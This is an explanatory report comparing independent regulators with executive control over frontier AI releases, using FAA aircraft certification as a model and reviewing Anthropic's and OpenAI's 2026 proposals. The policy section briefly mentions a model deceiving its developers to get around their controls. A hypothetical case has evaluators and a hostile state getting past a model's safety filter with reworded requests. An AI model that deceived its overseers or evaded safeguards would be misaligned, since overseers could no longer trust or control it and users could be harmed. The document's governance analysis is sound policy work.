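# Independent Regulators and Executive Control over Frontier AI Releases

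## The two ways of controlling AI releases

Governments have begun to claim a say in whether a company may release a powerful AI model and whether a model already in use must be withdrawn. There are two main ways to make these decisions. The first is through an arm's-length regulator, a specialist safety body that follows published rules and technical evidence and has some protection from both politicians and industry. Aviation authorities decide whether an aircraft may carry passengers in roughly this way. The second is executive control, in which the president, the White House or departments under presidential direction make the decision themselves. Both approaches came up in the United States in one week of June 2026. The chief executive of the AI company Anthropic called for binding safety rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs, and two days later the government used export law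 against Anthropic's newest models.

### Frontier models and what it means to release one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write code, answer legal questions and plan experiments, unlike software built for one job, such as reading X-rays. The definition is relative, so a model can drop off the frontier without changing if rivals pass it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, calls it a moving benchmark in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Center puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and counts Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the other frontier developers.

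Companies need to know in advance whether a statute applies to them, which is difficult if its definitions keep changing. Legislators therefore use quantities they can measure. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington research institute, US state bills often use the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model, along with thresholds for computing cost or revenue. The European Union sets a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models directly. The US federal government has chosen to measure skill at cyber operations, and plans to do so with classified tests. Because the tests are secret, a developer can't work out beforehand whether its model will cross the threshold, as it could with one based on training operations.

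Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that built it. A model that a company runs only for its own staff is unreleased, however capable it is, so a rule about releases does not apply to it.

The two forms of release differ in who holds a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud supplier controls. The user sends a request through an app or an API (a connection for other software) and receives only the answer. The developer can shut off the model for everyone, block particular countries or customers, or start with a few trusted partners and widen access later.

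When a developer releases downloadable weights, users receive the model file itself. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, share copies, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. An official can order the developer to take down the download page and press large hosting sites to do the same, but this does not remove copies already on private machines.

### Approval before release, recall after it

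Pre-release approval bars the release of a model until an authority permits it. Recall is an order to withdraw or restrict a model that has already been released. For a hosted model, recall is an alternative to approval. The authority can allow the release, watch how people use the model and withdraw it if needed, although harm may occur in the meantime. For downloadable weights, recall mostly comes too late. Anyone who wants a government to be able to stop a dangerous open model therefore has to accept some form of approval in advance. This is why the same rules can seem mild to a company selling hosted access and severe to one that gives its weights away.

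It has been hard to persuade legislators to grant either power. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed duties concerning the full shutdown of dangerous models. CSIS finds no such provision in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The idea returned in Congress in July 2026, after a hacking incident involving OpenAI, with a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have both powers. He wrote in a June essay that the release of models that fall short of high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*).

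### Five questions

Either an independent regulator or the executive could hold either power, so the two designs are better distinguished by who sets the standard, who tests the models, who decides on release, who hears appeals, and who pays.

If a standard is published, companies can plan for it and outsiders can check whether the authority applied it evenly. An authority that cannot test a model has to rely on the developer's account of what the model does. The tester may be a government laboratory, the developer's own staff, or a third-party evaluator, meaning an outside organisation that tests a model and judges its risks. For the decision itself, the key question is who can dismiss the person who makes it. An appeal is useful only if someone other than the original decision-maker hears it while the model is still worth selling. A regulator also has a reason to please whoever funds it,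 whether that is the companies that pay its fees or the politicians who vote on its yearly budget.

| Question | Arms-length regulator | Industry-funded body | Agency inside a department | Executive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The regulator, in published rules | The body, under a government supervisor | The agency, often as guidance | The White House or a department, perhaps in secret |
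| Who tests? | Its own staff or approved evaluators | Its own staff or approved evaluators | Its own staff, often by agreement with developers | Whichever agencies the president assigns |
| Who decides? | Officials with some job protection | The body, subject to its supervisor | The head of the department, where the law gives a power to decide | The president, or officials whom the president can dismiss |
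| Who hears the appeal? | A review panel, then a court | The supervisor, then a court | The department, then a court | The same officials, or a court if the company has grounds to sue |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or companies through fees fixed by law | Member companies | Taxpayers, through the department's budget | Taxpayers, through existing budgets |

The outer columns are ideal types that mark the ends of a range, and real institutions combine answers from different columns. The industry-funded body is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency. American stockbrokers have worked under one for decades. An industry-funded body is more independent of the president than a government department is, but less independent of the companies. The range therefore measures two kinds of independence, and a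 change in one need not bring a change in the other.

An agency inside a department already exists in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. It tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which give it no veto. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for telling the public about the testing. CAISI also had no statute of its own when a House committee advanced a bill in June to write it into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). CAISI therefore settles who tests the models but leaves the other four questions largely open. A future Congress could build a regulator around it, but a president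 could also use its findings to make the decision alone.

### Capture, interference and the courts

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because the companies have the engineers and data the regulator needs, can offer its staff jobs later, and attend far more meetings than the public does. When Anthropic asked for regulation, Axios expected critics to voice a similar suspicion, that the company was proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

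Political interference is the use of regulatory power to reward, punish or favour for reasons unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that controls early access to new models and, before an election, secretly grants trusted-partner status to the Republican National Committee but denies it to the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the Center acknowledges that the action against Anthropic in June may have been legitimate. But when decisions are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether they were made for sound reasons or to settle a grudge.

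An arm's-length regulator is protected mainly against political interference, and its critics worry mainly about capture by the companies it regulates. Executive control is more exposed to political interference, and it does not prevent capture either, since companies can also lobby a president.

Judicial review, a court's power to examine and overturn an official decision, is a check on both. A court usually asks whether the official had legal authority, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons, rather than redoing the engineering. According to an analysis of the June executive order in Just Security, a law and policy journal, a mandatory permit scheme needs an existing or new statute, and courts would quickly stop a scheme that had neither. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech is a further obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting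 open release or API access would be an administrative prior restraint, a system in which officials must clear expression before it reaches the public. American courts distrust such systems. But the paper also argues that the First Amendment likely does not protect the weights themselves, so the question is unsettled.

A court also needs a decision to review, and there may be no order if officials merely ask a company to hold a model back and the company agrees.

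### From licensing proposals to federal intervention

Proposals to license AI models predate the present dispute. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful frontier models, governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit, and President Joe Biden signed a broad executive order on AI safety. President Donald Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and his administration began removing regulation. States, meanwhile, added regulation. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (S.B. 53) in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December.

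Federal policy shifted in April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. This caused alarm in Washington (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). In May Trump postponed signing an order on the subject, and on 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of new models (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). Amodei published his call for binding rules on 10 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but objected to such a process as a long-term default (RANE, *From Laissez Faire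 to Licensing*, 2026). The administration cleared a broad launch in July. It completed the framework for voluntary review in August but had still not made it public in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

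### What US law requires

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. The binding rules written specifically for frontier developers are state laws about disclosure. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to maintain and publish a safety framework, with redactions if necessary, that describes the severe harms a model might cause and the measures against them. Developers must also assess their models for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents. New York requires these reports within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on the severity of the incident. According to CSIS, state bills usually set the threshold for severe harm at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

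Neither California's law nor New York's requires developers to get anyone's consent or a third-party evaluation before a release. Earlier drafts of both required the evaluation, but under the final texts developers only have to disclose whether they used one. Illinois's S.B. 315, which CSIS described in mid-2026 as recently approved, does require third-party evaluation, though CSIS still groups it with the light-touch laws.

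The Trump administration wants to replace these state laws with a single national rule. A December 2025 order created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened some federal funding, but by the following June the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The most developed federal substitute is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026. Its main requirements are risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This approach is closer to the state laws than to aircraft certification. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven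 bills had reached the House floor, and no federal frontier law had followed by early December.

On paper, Executive Order 14409 does not fill the gap, because it expressly declines to authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, argued that the order had in practice produced an involuntary preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress, from a different political direction, reached much the same view in August. The events of June and July partly support them, since one company lost the ability to offer its models and the next waited for the government before launching widely. Whether that amounts to a licensing system depends partly on the federal framework, which the public has not seen. In mid-October, Conner (2026)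 was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it.

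## How aviation authorities certify aircraft

Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for binding rules and named the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model for regulating AI. The FAA decides whether a new type of airliner may carry passengers in the United States. Unlike the federal framework for testing AI models, the FAA's rules and procedures are public, so anyone can study how it certifies aircraft and ask which steps would suit a frontier model.

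### From application to approved design

An airliner needs three certificates. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the manufacturer's ability to reproduce that design, and an airworthiness certificate approves one finished aircraft. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the work leading to the first two into seven phases, most of which concern the design.

The manufacturer first briefs the FAA on the proposed aircraft and applies for a type certificate. The FAA assigns a project manager, estimates how many staff it will need and makes an initial risk assessment. It then establishes the certification basis, which is the specific set of rules the design must meet. Aircraft with 20 or more seats, or a maximum take-off weight above 19,000 pounds, fall into the strictest category (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*).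 The government has amended the rules for large transport aircraft more than 130 times, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

When existing rules don't adequately cover a new feature, the FAA can write special conditions, which are extra criteria meant to secure an equivalent level of safety. It can also grant an exemption, or accept an unusual safety measure if the manufacturer shows that the measure protects people equally well. Elias found that the FAA relied increasingly on special conditions as flight controls became automated, mainly for software, cybersecurity and how pilots interact with the machine.

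Next the manufacturer writes certification plans, which explain how it will show compliance with each regulation, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA checks that the method is technically sound and settles the acceptance criteria. The company therefore knows the criteria before it runs the test, and neither side can easily change them after seeing the result.

Some certification requirements are numerical. A safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI statistically. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no programme of test flights could demonstrate such a rate directly. Engineers have to argue that an aircraft meets the limit, using the failure rates of individual parts and the backups in the design.

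For software, the manufacturer follows an industry standard called DO-178C, which has five levels of rigour depending on how bad a failure would be. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), the highest level applies to software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, and it requires developers to trace every system requirement down to the source code and tests, and every piece of code back up to a requirement. Code that no requirement calls for counts as a fault even if it works correctly.

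FAA inspectors then check that the prototypes conform to the design, and they authorise and oversee official flight tests while the manufacturer corrects any problems. After a final board confirms that the design has met every requirement, the FAA issues the type certificate.

### Production, service and grounding

Before granting a production certificate, the FAA audits the manufacturer's quality system, including its control over suppliers. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the holder can then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds "without further showing". Someone must still examine each finished aircraft and confirm that it matches the approved type.

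A new aircraft type typically takes five to nine years to certify, according to the FAA. An amended type certificate, for a changed version of an approved aircraft, typically takes three to five. Broderick reports in *How The Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Derailed A Century Of Delegation* that approvals have recently been slower than ever, partly because a 2020 law requires more scrutiny. The manufacturer is still building and testing for much of the certification period, so these figures do not measure how long a finished aircraft waits for approval.

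A type certificate normally stays valid indefinitely, but the FAA continues to monitor the aircraft. Airlines and repair stations must report serious failures and defects, and the FAA looks for patterns in the reports. If it finds a safety deficiency, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders operators to inspect, repair or replace a component or to update its software. In rare cases it suspends or revokes a type certificate. It can also ground a whole fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes.

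Type certification corresponds to pre-release approval of an AI model, and grounding corresponds to a recall. The airworthiness directive falls between the two and has received less attention in the debate about AI. Airlines can often keep flying an aircraft while they carry out the repair a directive requires. A similar power over hosted models would let a regulator order a developer to strengthen a safeguard by a set date without taking the model away from its users.

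### Delegated certification

The FAA supplements its own staff with private engineers, inspectors and other specialists, called delegates, who carry out checks on its behalf. Many delegates work for the manufacturer whose product they examine, and others are independent consultants. In 2021, by Elias's count, the FAA's certification service had about 1,350 staff to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers, and the Seattle office that dealt mainly with Boeing's airliners had about 40 staff.

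Federal aviation agencies have used private examiners since the 1920s, before the FAA existed. In 2005 the FAA added Organization Designation Authorization, a programme for delegating to whole companies. An approved company runs an internal unit whose members act for the FAA. By March 2021, 13 manufacturers could carry out type certification of their own products. Boeing could also handle production and airworthiness certification.

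The U.S. Code lets the FAA administrator delegate to a "qualified private person" the examination, testing and inspection that a certificate requires, and even the issuing of the certificate. The administrator can withdraw the delegation at any time and for any reason. Anyone affected by a delegate's action can ask the administrator to reconsider it, and the administrator must change or reverse the action if it proves unreasonable.

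Since December 2020, the law has also limited what the FAA may delegate. Some design features on a large airliner could cause a catastrophic or hazardous condition if they failed. Except for routine tasks, the FAA may not delegate findings of compliance for such a feature until its own staff have reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour, such as how quickly a pilot will react to an alarm.

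The FAA itself chooses the safety standards, makes the key decisions on each project, and stays directly involved with novel technology. It has delegated less since the 2020 reforms. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes technical advisory boards that look for new features whose failure could be catastrophic and check whether FAA specialists have reviewed all the major issues.

The main reason for delegation is a shortage of staff. The FAA acknowledges that it lacks the resources to keep up with a growing industry, and says that using delegates frees its own engineers to work on critical and unfamiliar questions. Funding is another reason. In 2007 the agency asked for authority to charge companies for certification, as the government does for drug testing and food inspection. Congress had still not agreed twelve years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation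 of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019), and the FAA relied on delegation instead.

The FAA denies that this arrangement is self-certification, and treats delegates as legally distinct from their employers while they do the FAA's work. But their employers still pay their salaries. Congress evidently thought the legal distinction gave too little protection, because the 2020 law made it illegal for a company to put undue pressure on members of its certification unit. In 2022 the FAA also required companies to investigate every allegation of interference and report the results.

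### A separate accident investigator

After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency from the FAA, establishes the cause. It sends investigators to the site, who can examine flight logs and maintenance records and interview staff. It has no regulatory powers, as *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains. The NTSB can recommend a change to a design or to pilot training, but the FAA decides on the remedy and orders it.

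A regulator that approved a faulty design has a reason to blame the pilot or the weather, so an investigator who had no part in the approval is freer to report the regulator's mistake. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, argues that companies tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate. It also draws on earlier work by Chatzipanagiotis, who recommends that the European Union's AI incident rules follow aviation in separating reports from questions of liability, so that people can admit an error without building a legal case against themselves.

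*AI threats to national security* proposes giving a government agency the power to investigate AI incidents and to make developers change their security measures, and it cites aviation as a precedent. In aviation, however, separate agencies hold these two powers. Combining them might speed up the response to an incident, but the agency would then have to judge whether its own earlier orders had contributed to it.

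### The FAA's legal position

The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation, though people who call for an "FAA for AI" often assume that it is an independent commission. Under the U.S. Code, the president appoints the administrator with the Senate's consent, and the administrator generally reports to the secretary of transportation. The term is five years, so an administrator can outlast the president who made the appointment. But the provisions on the office contain no for-cause protection, and a fixed term alone does not stop a president from dismissing the administrator over policy.

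Other parts of the law do give the administrator some independence. The law assigns certification to the administrator, and the secretary cannot move it elsewhere in the department without a statute or a formal reorganisation plan. The administrator's safety decisions are "administratively final", which means that a company cannot appeal them to the secretary. The law also bars both officials from submitting their decisions for approval to a committee or council that a president has set up by executive order. A White House panel of the kind a president might create for AI therefore could not legally take over approving aircraft.

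The secretary has more control over new regulations. A regulation needs the secretary's advance approval if it would cost the private sector $250 million or more in a year or is significant in certain other ways. If the secretary does not respond within 30 days, it counts as approved. The secretary may not require approval of other regulations. In an emergency, the administrator can issue a regulation that would normally need approval without it, but must rescind the regulation if the secretary objects within five working days.

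The FAA administrator may not hold a financial interest in an aviation business. The agency employs its own engineers, scientists and test pilots. A company that objects to one of its orders can seek judicial review under the U.S. Code. Foreign authorities provide an outside check, because they must accept the FAA's certificate before an American manufacturer can sell abroad. Together, these safeguards make it awkward to interfere in a particular case. To favour one manufacturer, a president would have to override findings that engineers had already recorded when applying published rules.

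The FAA is less protected financially, because it depends on Congress for funding and a government shutdown can delay any certification work that needs FAA staff. In the earlier comparison of designs, it falls between an agency inside a department and an arm's-length regulator. An AI regulator modeled on the FAA would not be an independent commission, which Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, doubts Congress has the constitutional power to create.

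### How far the comparison with AI holds

Aviation engineers broadly agree on what counts as a failure, and they can use decades of accidents and defect reports to estimate how often one will happen. *Bounding the Black Box* finds no measure in AI regulation comparable to one failure in a billion hours. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) considers aviation a useful example of a mature system, but notes that what an AI evaluation should measure is more contested than an airworthiness standard. AI also lacks a long accident record. Aviation's rules improved after disasters, but an AI regulator would have to write many of its rules without waiting for the disasters it most wants to prevent.

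Aviation regulators also struggle to certify machine learning. Zietsman quotes a European aviation study's finding that in such systems "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". A neural network's behaviour comes from its training, so an inspector has no line of code to trace back to a requirement. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have fitted machine learning into conventional certification only up to the middle of the five levels, and only for selected uses such as recognising runway signs. If nobody can yet certify a small network for an aircraft's most critical functions, a frontier model could not meet that standard either. An AI regulator could still exist, but it would have to decide on weaker evidence than the FAA demands.

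Zietsman thinks that part of aviation's discipline still carries over to AI. The written instructions and policies that govern an AI system don't change between runs, so a reviewer can check whether evidence supports each claim in them and when that evidence goes out of date. In aviation, if a software tool used in certification moves to a new environment, the applicant must show that the earlier approval still holds. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer that connected an approved model to new tools would have to explain why the old test results still applied.

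Stoica (2026), a Berkeley computer scientist and founder of several technology companies, objects to approval before release. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica asks how anyone could predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when it was certified. Carpenter (2024), writing about drug-style approval, adds that the product to be regulated is hard to define and that some AI harms are too uncertain for anyone to assign them a probability. An airliner may meet unexpected weather, but its job stays the same, whereas users may ask an AI system to do tasks as different as writing software and planning a chemistry experiment.

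Stoica would rely on continuous assessment of how AI systems behave in use, through what he calls a safety management system. Aviation already uses this idea. The 2020 law requires aircraft manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and reducing risks, and airworthiness directives deal with faults that appear only in service. Stoica also accepts testing before release as a baseline. His main disagreement with those who want an FAA for AI is therefore about whether a poor test result should be enough to stop a release.

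Defenders of the analogy would address the problem of unlimited uses by narrowing the test. Amodei would limit it to four dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, so evaluators would not have to foresee everything a customer might do. This makes the task manageable, though a model that fails to break into a network on its own may still succeed once someone gives it better tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid the difficulty by regulating large developers instead of particular models. The FAA regulates both aircraft and their manufacturers, since a production certificate depends on how a company runs its factory and controls its suppliers.

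Speed is the most common practical complaint. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, contrasts the FAA's five to nine years with AI development cycles of months. A model's commercial life is often only 10 to 15 months, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public within three months of announcing Mythos Preview. Castro's comparison exaggerates the likely delay, because AI evaluators do not have to wait for anyone to build and fly a prototype. But even a three-month review would take up 20 to 30 percent of such a model's commercial life. A workable system would need a faster route for modest updates, similar to the amended type certificate, and a rule for deciding when an updated model counts as a new one. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports mandatory vetting, recommends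 an iterative process.

Aircraft certification also rests on two assumptions that hold less well for AI: that the danger begins when the aircraft enters service, and that the authority controls who may fly it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers of frontier models need a duty of care extending beyond the risks of deployment, which would cover a model still inside the company. An uncertified foreign airliner cannot enter American passenger service unnoticed, but Castro points out that Americans will be able to download open models released abroad. An FAA for AI would therefore have the most control over hosted models from domestic companies.

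Anthropic (2026) concedes in its policy framework that the evaluation of frontier AI is a "young" discipline. Castro would respond by leaving testing voluntary and giving CAISI more money. Bullock (2026) instead argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that Congress should start building technical expertise and regulatory skill before an emergency makes them necessary, because they take longer than days or months to develop. The FAA's history gives this argument some support, since the agency inherited decades of experience in examining aircraft and still needs the manufacturers' engineers. Amodei thinks the comparison with aircraft may not last, because the most powerful systems could come to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and might then need stricter controls than an aviation regulator applies.

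## An aviation-style regulator for AI models

Alongside Amodei's essay, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a more detailed proposal for a federal law. Developers of the largest models would have to test them for a few catastrophic dangers, publish the results, submit to an outside review and answer to a government agency. Anthropic leaves open which agency this would be and how independent of the president it should be. The essay takes a firm position on whether the agency should be able to stop a release, while the framework offers legislators a choice. OpenAI had given a different answer eight days earlier, and members of Congress have since drafted several more.

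### Which companies and which dangers

The law would apply only to companies that develop models using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A university that trained an enormous model on a modest budget would be exempt, as would a rich company that only built products on other firms' models. The agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects the computing needed to train a dangerous model to fall, and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make more sense. Critics argue that thresholds of this kind favour established companies, although as written they exempt small ones.

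The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development. Automated research is included because it could bring on the other three sooner. The framework does not cover fraud, discrimination or job losses.

Amodei defends this narrow scope by describing how his views changed. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody could tell what form the risks would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had learned from its voluntary safety policy that when requirements are fixed in advance, those that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort. It therefore supported only transparency laws in 2025. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and cites Mythos Preview as the best evidence.

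### What developers would publish

Every covered developer would write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it evaluates each risk and decides whether to release a model. The framework would name the corporate officer responsible for it. Each year the developer would certify to the agency that it had complied, and would face civil penalties for a material misrepresentation.

At least every six months, the developer would also publish a risk report on all the models it offers and any substantially riskier model it uses only internally. The report would describe what the models can do, how someone might use them to cause a catastrophe, and how much risk remains after the company's safeguards. Anthropic says redactions should still let a reader with only the public version reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has read the full report.

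A system card covers one model. The developer would have to publish one when it makes a model generally available if the model is materially more capable than its predecessors in any of the four areas, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. A minor update would not need one.

Developers would have to report serious incidents to the agency within 15 days of discovering them, compared with 72 hours in New York. These incidents include the theft of a model's weights, harm from one of the catastrophic risks, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. Developers would also have to report a model that deceived them to get around their controls, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reports would be exempt from public records laws.

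### The outside evaluator

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer. It would receive unredacted copies of the latest risk report and system cards, access to the company's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions.

The evaluator would then publish a review stating whether the developer's reasoning was sound, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether it disagreed about the level of risk. It would have to keep trade secrets and national security information confidential, but the developer generally could not otherwise restrict what the evaluator published, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. In this respect the evaluator would be freer than an FAA delegate employed by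 a manufacturer.

The weak point is that, as Anthropic concedes, a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Anthropic also worries about "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire whichever evaluator asks least of them. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least in high-stakes cases. The government or a common industry fund could pay evaluators so that they would not depend on the companies they judge. A government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself. Amodei would accept either an agency similar to the FAA or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

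### When the agency could act

Some penalties would apply under any version of the law. The agency could seek fines from a company that failed to run evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, and the fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. The power to stop a model is a separate matter. In the version that Anthropic describes, the agency would read the system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews and look for any of four violations:

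1. The developer has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the developer's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with safeguards active.

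Only the last of these requires a finding that a model is dangerous. The others let the agency act when the evidence is missing or poor, much as the FAA can withhold a certificate from a manufacturer that has not shown compliance.

The agency could fine a developer for deploying a model with inadequately controlled risks. It could also bar the developer from deploying further covered models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could order the developer to restrict access to a model already in use.

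Anthropic suggests three safeguards against abuse of these powers. The first is court enforcement, which would require the agency to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one itself. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the law could allow a provisional order that lapsed unless a court upheld it within a set period, or it could fast-track the lawsuit. The second is limited discretion. The agency could act only on the four listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The third is equal treatment. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could challenge a remedy through expedited judicial review.

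Limited discretion would make a political pretext harder to construct, because officials would need to cite a defective or alarming document. It would also restrict the agency to acting on what evaluators managed to find. If the government took over the evaluations, as Anthropic hopes it eventually might, the limit would constrain officials much less, since one part of the government could write the finding on which another relied.

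Amodei's demand for a power to block or reverse releases is firmer than anything in the framework. Anthropic lists that power under "possible approaches" and tells legislators that they can mix and match the remedies and safeguards, or begin with a lighter-touch model. Even Amodei's summary of the proposal refers to a power to "block or deter" deployment, and a large enough fine might count as deterrence. Congress could therefore enact the framework with fines alone, and the result would not much resemble aircraft certification.

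### An invented model, from training to release

Suppose a company called Northgate earns $2 billion a year from AI and spends $1.4 billion on research. In January it starts training a model, Alder, which will take 4 × 10^26 operations. Northgate easily meets Anthropic's thresholds, but nobody outside the company can stop the training, because a developer needs no permit to begin and the agency's remedies all concern deployment.

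By April, Northgate's engineers are using Alder to write code. The model is riskier than anything the company sells, so the risk report due in June must cover it. Northgate's own tests show that Alder can guide a user with modest training through a difficult step in making a pathogen. The company adds a filter to block such requests and reports that the remaining risk is low. At this stage, only Northgate's executives can withhold the model, and they rely on the company's own tests and safety framework to decide.

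The evaluator now reads the unredacted report and tests the model. Within two weeks its staff find a way to word requests that gets past the filter, and they publish a review that rates the risk as significant. They cannot forbid the release, but the agency can act on their finding. If Northgate launches Alder in July anyway, the agency can ask a court to fine the company or restrict access to the model. If Congress has allowed provisional orders, the agency can restrict access immediately and defend the order afterwards. Northgate could avoid this by repairing the filter and letting the evaluator test it again.

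The agency probably could not act in June, before the launch. The framework counts a finding of danger only if it concerns models "as deployed", and sets no waiting period between the evaluator's review and the release. The agency could block Alder in advance if Northgate had already broken a rule, for example by giving the evaluator two days with the model instead of two weeks. It might also argue that the engineers' internal use was already a deployment, since Anthropic also uses the word for internal use. A law meant to work like aircraft certification would need to settle whether the agency can act before launch, most simply by requiring a completed evaluation first.

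The limits on the agency also matter in other versions of the story. Suppose the evaluator finds nothing wrong, but intelligence analysts learn that a hostile state has got past the filter. An agency with limited discretion could not act on the analysts' view alone. Or suppose thieves copy Alder's weights in September. Northgate must report the theft within 15 days, but an incident is not one of the four violations. The agency would therefore need a new finding about the model's risk before it could restrict Alder, and no order to Northgate would recover the stolen copy.

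### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

Unlike Anthropic's framework, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would assess each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it would not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

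Congress would also set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. In Alder's case, CAISI might discover the flaw in the filter in June, and Northgate could still launch in July as long as it disclosed the finding. Northgate would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit if someone came to harm. OpenAI's proposal would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. That rule would not hurt Northgate here, because it requires only that an evaluation take place and does not spell out what happens after a poor result.

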